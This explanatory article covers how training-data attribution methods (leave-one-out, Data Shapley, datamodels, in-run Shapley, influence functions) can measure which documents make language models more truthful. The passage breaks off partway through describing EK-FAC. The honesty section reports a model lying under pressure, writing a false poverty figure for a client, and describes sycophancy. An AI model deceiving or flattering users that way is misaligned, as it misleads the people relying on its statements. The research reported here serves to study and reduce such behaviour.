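# Measuring which training documents make language models more truthful

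## What does it mean for a training document to make a model more truthful?

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training data changed a model's behaviour. A researcher picks something a language model does, such as its answer to a question about the moon, and attribution assigns each training document, or group of documents, a share of the responsibility. The number to be explained, called the target, can be the probability of a single answer or the accuracy on a whole test, but most methods were developed for the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. Predicting text differs from stating the truth, so a method that finds the documents that affect prediction may miss those that affect truthfulness.

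A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called parameters, and even a small model has millions of them.

Training sets those numbers. For each token in a training document, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the objective for whole texts as the average of −log p(x), where x is a text from the training distribution and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. To reduce the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which lists the rate at which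 the loss would rise if each parameter increased. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A document affects the model only through these steps, which combine with the steps from every other document. The final parameters don't record which steps came from which document, so attribution methods have to estimate each document's effect.

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to example answers, while preference training and reinforcement learning raise the probability of answers that people or an automatic scorer rate highly.

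### Factuality, calibration and honesty

"Truthful" covers at least three properties. One is factuality, which is how often the model's statements about the world are correct. For example, a correct statement would give the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres rather than 2,000.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier, which should be right on 80% of the images in a set if it is 80% confident on them. By the same standard, a language model that is 80% confident in each of a hundred quiz answers and gets eighty right is perfectly calibrated, even though it gets twenty wrong.

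A model is honest when it says what its own information supports, without deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. As a proxy for a model's belief, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say anything else. It then tests whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Suppose a model correctly answers a neutral question by saying that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, then writes 5% in a press statement for a client who wants a low figure. The model is lying, even though its belief is accurate. A model that believes a wrong figure and repeats it under pressure is honest but inaccurate. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is a milder failure of honesty. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life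 science* describes it as a side effect of the fine-tuning that makes models helpful.

Models sometimes improve on one property while getting worse on another. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Compute may not be what lowers honesty, since the models came from different developers with different post-training, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. Still, a researcher who used accuracy scores to rank these models by honesty would have put many of them in the wrong order. Accuracy can also improve without calibration improving. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but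 left the models overconfident, while fine-tuning left them much better calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern more broadly, with instruction tuning and training on human feedback damaging calibration even where accuracy improves.

Factuality alone can point two ways, depending on what goes in the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article, gives scores for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

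| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answers a slightly larger share of all the questions correctly, but 24% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 46% for the other model. The ranking of newer systems also depends on which measure is used, though the effect is weaker. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a running table of model scores, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test of factual recall, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall index, which penalises wrong guesses, by 54 to 46.

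A claim that a document made a model more truthful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the property and the scoring rule. A batch of fine-tuning examples that replaced "I don't know" with a best guess could raise the first kind of accuracy and lower the second. An attribution method would then rate the batch helpful or harmful depending on which one the user chose as the target.

### Why a lower loss is not more truth

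Take a question on which 60% of the web text repeats a myth and 40% states the truth. A model starts by giving the myth a probability of 0.3 and the truth 0.5, with the rest on other answers. Treating each answer as a single unit and using natural logarithms, its average loss on that text is

−(0.6 ln 0.3 + 0.4 ln 0.5) ≈ 1.00.

Training on the text moves the myth to 0.6 and the truth to 0.35. The loss is now

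−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.35) ≈ 0.73.

The model's loss, the only measure that pretraining uses, has fallen by more than a quarter, but its most likely answer has changed from true to false. More training on the same text will not fix this, because the model reaches the lowest possible loss on that text, about 0.67, when it assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the myth and 0.4 to the truth.

In the same training run, the pages that repeat the myth lowered the loss on all this text but raised the loss on the true answer alone from 0.69 to 1.05. Whether a researcher concludes that these pages helped or did harm therefore depends on which loss is the target.

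Small models trained in controlled experiments behave much like this arithmetic example. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical text that mixed correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule and made up 60% of the text, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs; at 80% of the text, it did so in 90%. With equal amounts of each, it showed no preference. But when each wrong solution contained its own random mistake, an 86-million-parameter model put 59% of the probability on the correct answer, where copying the frequencies would have given 50%. So truth has a modest advantage when the errors have no pattern. Popular misconceptions do have a pattern, and *TruthfulQA* (2021) documents models repeating them. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models,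 and one false rule that was constructed differently did less well against the truth, so it is still unclear which consistent errors models learn.

However, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements cluster. In a set of annotated news articles, the chance that two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if they were independent. A model that keeps track of whether a page is reliable can therefore predict the rest of the page better, which lowers its training loss. This is a good reason to expect a base model to represent truth internally, but a weaker reason to expect it to give true answers, because the same information helps it continue an unreliable page with more falsehoods.

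Calibration is more closely tied to the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that if a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss just by lowering its confidence, so pretraining should correct this kind of error. Their base models were indeed well calibrated on question-answering tests. But pretraining calibrates the model to text. In the myth example, the model learns to give a probability of 0.6 to an answer that 60% of pages give, which is the right probability for predicting the next page but a poor estimate of whether the answer is true.

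Deleting every myth from the training data would not stop a model from making false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a calibrated model trained on finite, error-free text will still get some facts wrong when there is no pattern to learn, such as a birthday missing from the data.

### Documents that shape an answer and documents that support it

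Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, and a search of its training data finds a page with that figure. The page supports the answer, but the model may have given the same answer without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support the output because they contain its exact words, paraphrase it or logically imply it. These sources can come from anywhere, and a second model that gave the same answer would get the same list. Contributive attribution considers only training documents, and compares the model with a counterfactual one trained without a given document.

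A document can corroborate a fact without making the model more likely to state it. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, call one cause saturation: if the model can already complete a fact, training on a sentence that states it changes little. Conversely, a model can learn to say that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from text that mentions only Honolulu. Corroboration also doesn't establish truth, since a page that repeats a myth corroborates it.

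A training document's contribution to an output can be defined in two ways. The methods that Worledge and colleagues reviewed measured how much the loss on the output would change without the document. Contribution can also be defined by whether the output's meaning would change. If removing a page changed the answer from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters", the page would not count as a contributor to the meaning, however much the loss changed. It would count if the answer became "At least 3,000 kilometers".

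The second version is closer to truthfulness in one way, because readers see the model's answers and not its probabilities. But an answer can change meaning and still be true, as "at least 3,000 kilometers" is, so a test for changed meaning can't show whether the change was for the worse. It also misses gradual shifts. If a page raised the myth's probability from 0.3 to 0.45 while the truth stayed at 0.5, the test would detect no effect.

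### Removing, reweighting and replacing

"Without the document" is one of several possible comparisons. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how the output would change if an example "were removed or reweighted", which covers two of them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sets out three. Here f denotes the target and θ the trained parameters.

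- Removing document z gives f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z comes from training without z. Because training involves chance, the comparison has to take in more than one run.
- Reweighting gives the document a weight of 1 + ε in place of 1 and asks for the slope ∂f/∂ε at ε = 0: how fast the target starts to move as the document begins to count slightly more.
- Replacing part of the mixture changes the proportions of the training data from w to w′, and gives f(θ with w′) − f(θ with w).

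Suppose 1,000 pages address the question, 600 with the myth and 400 with the truth, and an idealised model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the pages. Removing one myth page lowers the myth's probability from 600/1,000 to 599/999, a fall of 0.0004. The reweighting slope for that page is also 0.0004, so removal and reweighting agree for a single page. Neither effect is nearly large enough to change the answer, so someone who tested the 600 pages one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

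Removing 201 of the myth pages together puts the truth ahead, by 400 pages to 399. Adding up 201 of the slopes predicts a fall of only 0.08, which would leave the myth ahead at 0.52. The sum is too small because each removal shrinks the total number of pages, so later removals have a larger effect than the first. Replacing just 101 myth pages with true ones is also enough, because each replacement removes a myth page and adds a true one.

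Predictions from the slope are less reliable for real neural networks than for this toy example, even for single documents. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) used the slope to predict the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and the predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. For neural networks, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the match was often poor, and concluded that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining. Matlin and colleagues draw the practical rule that an estimate of one action's effect does not justify a different action.

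In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted four open models of one to seven billion parameters to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used reweighting slopes to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should matter most for this behaviour, then changed those examples and retrained the models. Doubling the weight of examples the slopes marked as helpful, or deleting those marked as harmful, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though the slopes describe exactly these changes. Rewriting the answers in the same examples as refusals reliably made the models decline more often.

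That last result matters because rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way had much less effect. Without that comparison it would be unsurprising, since training on examples of declining should make a model decline. The slopes were useful for finding examples where changing the content would have a large effect, even though they did not predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

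## What can retraining without a document reveal?

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it and see what changes. This avoids the approximation behind the reweighting slope, but the answer depends on which other documents stay in the training set. Suppose documents A and B state the same truth, document C states a myth, and a developer trains a model on every combination of the three. The models' accuracy on questions about the topic is:

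| Training documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A, B or both | 0.8 |
| C alone | 0.1 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.7 |

### Leave-one-out retraining

Let V(T) be the performance of a model trained on the whole training set T, averaged over several runs. The leave-one-out effect of document i is the performance lost by removing it:

φᵢ = V(T) − V(T without i)

A positive value means the document helped. To compute the values for n documents, the developer trains once on all of them, then retrains from scratch n times, leaving out a different document each time. In the example, A scores 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, B also scores 0, and C scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1.

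The score for C correctly shows that the myth does harm. A and B each correctly score zero, since deleting either one changes nothing while the other remains. But deleting both because of those scores would be a mistake, as accuracy would fall from 0.7 to 0.1. The same problem arises with any widely repeated fact or myth, such as the myth on the 600 pages considered earlier.

Redundant documents also make other attribution methods less accurate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found this consistently when it fine-tuned language models on invented facts, which made the source of each fact certain.

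### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, dealt with redundancy by borrowing the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the documents to an empty training set one at a time. A document's data Shapley value is the average change in performance when it joins, taken over every possible order:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
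|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **−0.1** |

Whichever of A and B comes first gets all the credit for the truth they share, so averaging over all the orders gives each of them half. The three values add up to 0.5, the total rise in accuracy from 0.2 to 0.7.

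The same average can be written as a sum over subsets:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here S runs over every subset of the other documents, |S| is the number of documents in it, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Ghorbani and Zou showed that, apart from a constant multiplier, only this formula meets three conditions:

- A document that never changes performance gets zero.
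- Two documents that always make the same difference get equal values.
- If performance is the sum of several scores, a document's value is the sum of its values for each score.

These are conditions for dividing credit fairly, and they do not ensure that a document's value predicts the effect of removing it. A's value is 0.3, but deleting A alone does not lower the score.

Ghorbani and Zou tested the values on three small data sets after deliberately mislabelling 10% or 20% of the examples. They inspected the examples from lowest value to highest and measured how quickly they found the errors. They found the errors fastest with Data Shapley on all three data sets. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for one of the models but did little better than random inspection for the other two. Mislabelled examples are the closest equivalent in these experiments to documents that state falsehoods,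 but the labelling errors were random, whereas documents that repeat a popular myth all make the same error.

### Any score can be the target

Both formulas work with any choice of V, which Ghorbani and Zou treat as a black box that takes a trained model and returns a number. V could be accuracy on a factual test, the negative of the calibration error, or the negative of the share of questions on which the model lies under pressure. Retraining is attractive for research on truthfulness mainly because it works with any test that the developer can run on the finished model. Gradient-based methods need a target that changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

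The third fairness condition makes some targets easier to work with than others. Accuracy is an average over questions, so a developer can calculate a document's value for each question and average the results. Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy across a group of answers, so it can't be calculated one question at a time, and the developer has to value documents for the test as a whole.

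Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested attribution scores by retraining and then measuring a trait in the model's answers instead of its loss. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on data sets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the examples that each attribution method ranked as most responsible for a trait they called "evil", retrained the model, and had another language model rate its answers for that trait from 0 to 100. Removing the examples lowered the rating substantially on every data set, and the results for sycophancy were largely similar.

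A document's value can depend heavily on the choice of performance measure. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) recalculated Shapley values under alternative measures and found that the values of most data points changed substantially.

### Cutting the cost

Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the documents, so n documents require 2ⁿ models. Ten documents require 1,024 models, and a hundred require about 10³⁰. Leave-one-out retraining needs only n + 1 models, but *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) still calls it prohibitively expensive for language models, whose training sets can contain billions of documents.

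One way to reduce n is to value whole sources instead of single documents. Ghorbani and Zou did this with medical records from 22 British health centres, and found that one centre's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. A developer could treat websites in the same way. But 22 sources still have about four million subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou also estimate the average by Monte Carlo sampling, which means using a random sample of the possible orders:

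1. Put the documents in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retraining and measuring performance after each addition.
3. Credit each document with the change it caused.
4. Repeat with new orders until the averages settle.

To save more time, Ghorbani and Zou stop partway through an order once performance is within a set tolerance of V(T), and give the remaining documents zero for that order. They found that this introduced no significant bias in their experiments, but the tolerance has to be smaller than the effects of interest. With a tolerance of 0.15 in the three-document example, any order that begins with A or B would stop after one document, because 0.8 is within 0.15 of 0.7. C would then get its −0.1 only in the two orders where it comes first, so its average would shrink to −0.03, hiding most of the harm done by the myth.

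### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned attribution into a prediction problem. A datamodel is a simple formula that takes a list of which documents were in the training set and predicts the target. In the linear version, each document has a fixed weight:

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, adding up the weights of the documents in S

To find the weights, the developer:

1. draws many random subsets, each containing a fixed fraction α of the training data;
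2. trains a model on each subset and records the target f(S);
3. chooses the weights that minimise the average of (g(S) − f(S))² plus a penalty λ Σ |θᵢ|, which pushes the weights of irrelevant documents to zero;
4. tests the formula's predictions on subsets that were not used to fit it.

Training the models takes most of the computation, but the developer can reuse them for every target. After fitting a datamodel for accuracy, the developer can fit another for a lying rate with only extra testing and another regression.

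Ilyas and colleagues leave the choice of target open but advise against using a right-or-wrong score for a single test example. Such a score discards information about the model's confidence, and linear regression is poorly suited to a target with only two values. They used the margin instead, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. Accuracy on a long test is less of a problem as a target because it can take many values.

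In the main datamodels experiment, researchers trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. The margins that the datamodels predicted had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of newly trained models. The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing specially chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96. For about half of the test photographs, removing some 200 training images was enough to make the classifier wrong. Mislabelling 35 had the same effect, so mislabelled images did more damage to these classifiers than missing ones.

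Doing this many training runs is hard with language models because each run takes much longer. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, takes about four days, so training it 300,000 times would take that processor more than 3,000 years.

Linear datamodels also have trouble with redundancy. Fitted to all eight combinations in the three-document example, with no penalty, the best formula is

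0.35 + 0.3 (if A is present) + 0.3 (if B is present) − 0.1 (if C is present).

The weights match the Shapley values, but every prediction is wrong by 0.15. With all three documents, for instance, the formula gives 0.85 when the true accuracy is 0.7. The formula cannot represent the fact that B adds nothing when A is present. A fourth term, −0.6 when A and B are both present, would allow an exact fit.

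Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, measured how much interactions between groups of training data matter. They trained small models on a reasoning task with 24 groups of data, some interchangeable and others useful only in combination. When fitted to 1,024 subsets, a linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.67 on new subsets, while a datamodel that could represent interactions reached 0.07. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on associations between people, sports and music. There, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation and a single interaction model explained 67%. Adding a term for every pair of groups did not improve on the linear datamodel in this experiment, so pairwise terms were not enough to capture the interactions.

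The regression's weights also depend on the fraction α. Suppose ten pages state a fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. A random half of the data will miss all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so the regression will have very few examples of models trained without the fact, and it will give each page a weight near zero, just as leave-one-out retraining does. With a random tenth of the data, all ten pages will be missing in about a third of the draws. Ilyas and colleagues found that different values of α suited different kinds of removal, which is a reason to use small subsets when looking for the source of a common fact.

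### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining can also test cheaper attribution methods. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. An attribution method gives each document a score τᵢ for some output of the model. Adding up the scores of the documents in a subset S gives a prediction for a model trained on that subset. The evaluator draws m random subsets of equal size, retrains on each, and calculates

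score = rank correlation between Σ τᵢ (over i in Sⱼ) and f(Sⱼ), for j = 1, …, m.

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the results. The final score is an average over many test outputs. Park and colleagues estimate it from 100 to 500 retrained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reduced the number of training runs by a factor of two to five by correcting for chance differences between runs, but its largest language model was still GPT-2.

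A high score shows only that a method is good at ranking random subsets of one size. In the three-document example, the subsets of two documents have accuracies of 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. Leave-one-out values predict 0, −0.1 and −0.1 for these subsets, while Shapley values predict 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both methods get a perfect score, although leave-one-out rates A as worthless and Shapley rates it as valuable. Random subsets also seldom omit every copy of a common fact, so a high score doesn't show that a method can predict the effect of deleting every page that states that fact.

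### Scoring data during a single run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. Each training step uses a batch of documents, and its effect is small enough to approximate easily. Their method, in-run data Shapley, therefore divides the credit at each step and adds up the results. In its simplest form, the credit that document z receives at step t for lowering the loss on a validation text v is

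ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, v) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

where ηₜ is the step size, θₜ the current parameters and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss. The product is positive when the change that improves the model's prediction of z also improves its prediction of v. A more accurate version adds a term for the interaction between documents in the same batch, so that copies share the credit.

The simple version runs almost as fast as ordinary training because it calculates these products without storing a separate gradient for each document. The version with interactions takes about twice as long. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of text, about 16% of the passages received negative values. A new model trained without those passages needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

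The faster method restricts the developer's choice of target. The formula requires a gradient, and accuracy has no useful one because a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change which answers are right. The developer has to use a loss instead, and must either choose the validation texts before training starts or save copies of the model along the way. The GPT-2 result therefore shows an improvement in predicting text and isn't evidence about truthfulness.

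In-run values also differ from retraining results because they divide the credit for what happened in one run, without working out how later steps would have gone if a document had been missing. If A appears in an early batch and B in a late one, A will probably get most of the credit, because the model has already learned the fact by the time it reaches B. The original technique assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with a more elaborate procedure called Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) develops a version for Adam.

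### When Shapley values mislead

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that keeping the training documents with the highest data Shapley values can work no better than choosing documents at random. Its example has three data owners and a test that covers three topics equally. In the first case, each owner has data on a different topic. In the second, owners 1 and 2 have the same data on two topics, and owner 3 has data on the remaining one. Every owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. In the first case, training on data from owners 1 and 3 gives the same accuracy as training on data from owners 1 and 2. In the second, it gives an accuracy of 1 rather than 2/3. A developer therefore can't tell from the values alone which pair to choose.

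They proved a general version of this result. If performance can depend on the data in any way at all, no rule that compares two data sets by their Shapley values alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof also covers leave-one-out values.

The same thing can happen with true and false documents. If the earlier example also included a document D, which stated a second truth and raised accuracy by 0.2 whatever else was present, D's Shapley value would be 0.2. A developer who could keep only two documents and chose them by Shapley value would pick A and B, at 0.3 each, and get an accuracy of 0.8, while keeping A and D would give 1.0.

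Wang, Yang and colleagues also identified conditions under which Shapley values do select the best data. One is that the data divide into good and bad examples, and swapping a bad one for a good one never lowers performance. If the developer keeps as many examples as there are good ones, the examples with the highest values will be exactly the good ones. Another is that performance rises with a sum of fixed weights, one for each example, though not necessarily linearly. Their experiments fit this account. On clean data, subsets with high Shapley values did about as well as random ones, and sometimes worse. When many of the labels were wrong, the high-value subsets matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

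*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) objects that the negative theorem allows any relationship between data and performance, while real training produces only some of them, so the theorem's conclusion may not apply in practice. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the poor results on clean data. A method called DsDm chooses data using datamodels instead. The evidence supports using Shapley values to find false documents in a mixed collection more than it supports using them to choose among true documents that repeat one another.

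## How do influence functions estimate a document's effect without retraining?

An influence function calculates the reweighting slope from the trained model's gradients, so a developer can score every document after a single training run. The idea comes from 1970s statistics. Neural networks violate its assumptions, and current methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

### Deriving the formula

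Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training documents, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. At a minimum every slope is zero:

∇J(θ*) = 0

Now give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ(θ, z), where ℓ is the loss on one document. The minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where the slopes are again zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

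H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(θ*, z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of J. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters leave the minimum. Document z can move the parameters only a little where the loss rises sharply, because moving them further would raise the loss on the other documents too much, but it can move them further where the loss is nearly flat. The inverse H⁻¹ turns the document's gradient into the resulting shift.

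The last step multiplies that shift by the gradient of the target f:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

Because J is an average over n documents, setting ε to 1/n counts z twice, and setting ε to −1/n removes z. The predicted effect of removing z is therefore the influence multiplied by −1/n.

Papers differ on the sign of a helpful document's influence. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which brought the technique to deep learning, uses the loss on a test example as the target, so a helpful document has a negative influence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the log probability of an answer, so a helpful document has a positive influence if the answer is true. The examples below follow this second convention, which matches the sign of leave-one-out and Shapley values.

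### A worked example

Return to the 1,000 pages of which 600 repeat a myth and 400 state the truth. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives the myth the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), leaving 1 − p for the truth. Training brings p to 0.6. At that point:

- the slope of the loss is p − 1 = −0.4 on a myth page and p = 0.6 on a true page;
- the Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.24;
- the target, ln(1 − p), has a slope of −p = −0.6.

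The influence of a myth page is −(−0.6) × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = −1, and the influence of a true page is −(−0.6) × (1/0.24) × 0.6 = 1.5. The true page has the larger effect because the model predicts it less well, so its gradient is larger.

The formula divides by 1,000 and predicts that removing one myth page will raise the log probability of the truth by 0.001. Retraining on the remaining 999 pages would raise it by ln(1,000/999), or about 0.0010005.

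The Hessian only rescales the scores when there is a single parameter, but with more parameters it can change their order. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 1), and the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter, which affects many documents, and 0.5 along the second, which affects few. Page A has the same format as the question and a gradient of (−2, 0). Page B states the relevant fact and has a gradient of (0, −1).

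| Score | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Hessian | 2 | 1 |
| With the Hessian | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/0.5 = 2 |

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* reports a similar effect in a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a new 7, because the model treated them as very different from the new one. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help. Similarly, a page about the moon could share most of its words with a question about the moon and still make the right answer less likely.

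### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Dropping the Hessian leaves the product of two gradients, a score that researchers call gradient similarity. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this product. A training step on document z moves the parameters by −η ∇ℓ(θ, z), where η is the step size, so it changes the target by about −η ∇f · ∇ℓ(θ, z). TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps that used z. To save computation, the practical version works from a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

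TracIn(z) = −Σ ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over checkpoints t

The simplest form of In-Run Data Shapley uses the same product at every step. TracIn does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, so it can be applied before training finishes, and it accounts for the model's state at different points in training. But it treats every change as permanent, so z still gets full credit even if later documents undo its effect.

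The score also grows with the size of a document's gradient. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that some outlier examples have such large gradients that the method overestimates their influence. Without the Hessian, page A would outrank page B. When Grosse and colleagues ranked training text for an 810-million-parameter language model by gradient products alone, the top results had no noticeable relation to the question. When they also accounted for curvature, which the Hessian measures, they found text that clearly overlapped with the question.

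### Networks without a single minimum

The derivation requires a unique minimum with curvature in every direction. If the loss in the two-parameter example were completely flat along the second parameter, page B's influence would be 1/0. Large networks have many flat directions because many parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can still be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is then undefined.

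Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. They also add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping:

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

Damping prevents division by zero but can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, a λ of 0.5 gives page A a score of 0.44 and page B a score of 1. A λ of 10 gives them scores of 0.14 and 0.10, so A ranks first, as it does when curvature is ignored.

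*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared such estimates with the results of actual retraining on a range of image classifiers. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks and often wrong for deep, wide ones. Their accuracy also varied with the test image and with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

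*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* offers the main defence. Its experiments split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts, and found that little of it came from inaccurate calculation. The damped formula closely estimates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compute it for the removal of z, a researcher starts from the trained model and adjusts the parameters to minimise the sum of:

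- the mismatch between the model's new and old predictions on the training data;
- minus a small multiple of the loss on z, which makes the model worse at predicting z;
- (λ/2) times the squared distance from the trained parameters.

The PBRF thus describes a model that has become slightly worse at one document while changing as little as possible otherwise. Damping sets the price of moving the parameters. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss had these correlations with the measured ones:

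| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining columns are hard to interpret because the experiments deleted only 20 random examples, one at a time, and a single example has a small effect. Further training also changes a network that has not finished training, whether or not an example is missing. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also examined the metrics and procedures behind the claim that influence functions are fragile, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

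Still, the defence covers only some uses. The PBRF may be informative for a developer who wants to know what an existing model's answer depends on. But deciding which pages to leave out of the next training run requires knowing the effect of training from scratch, and a close match to the PBRF is not evidence that influence functions estimate that effect well.

### EK-FAC

Even the damped formula is impossible to compute directly for a language model. With a billion parameters, the curvature table would have 10¹⁸ entries. Early work avoided building the table by solving for (G + λI)⁻¹∇f iteratively, but this can take thousands of steps for each question, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

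Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works in four steps:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring curvature that involves two layers at once.
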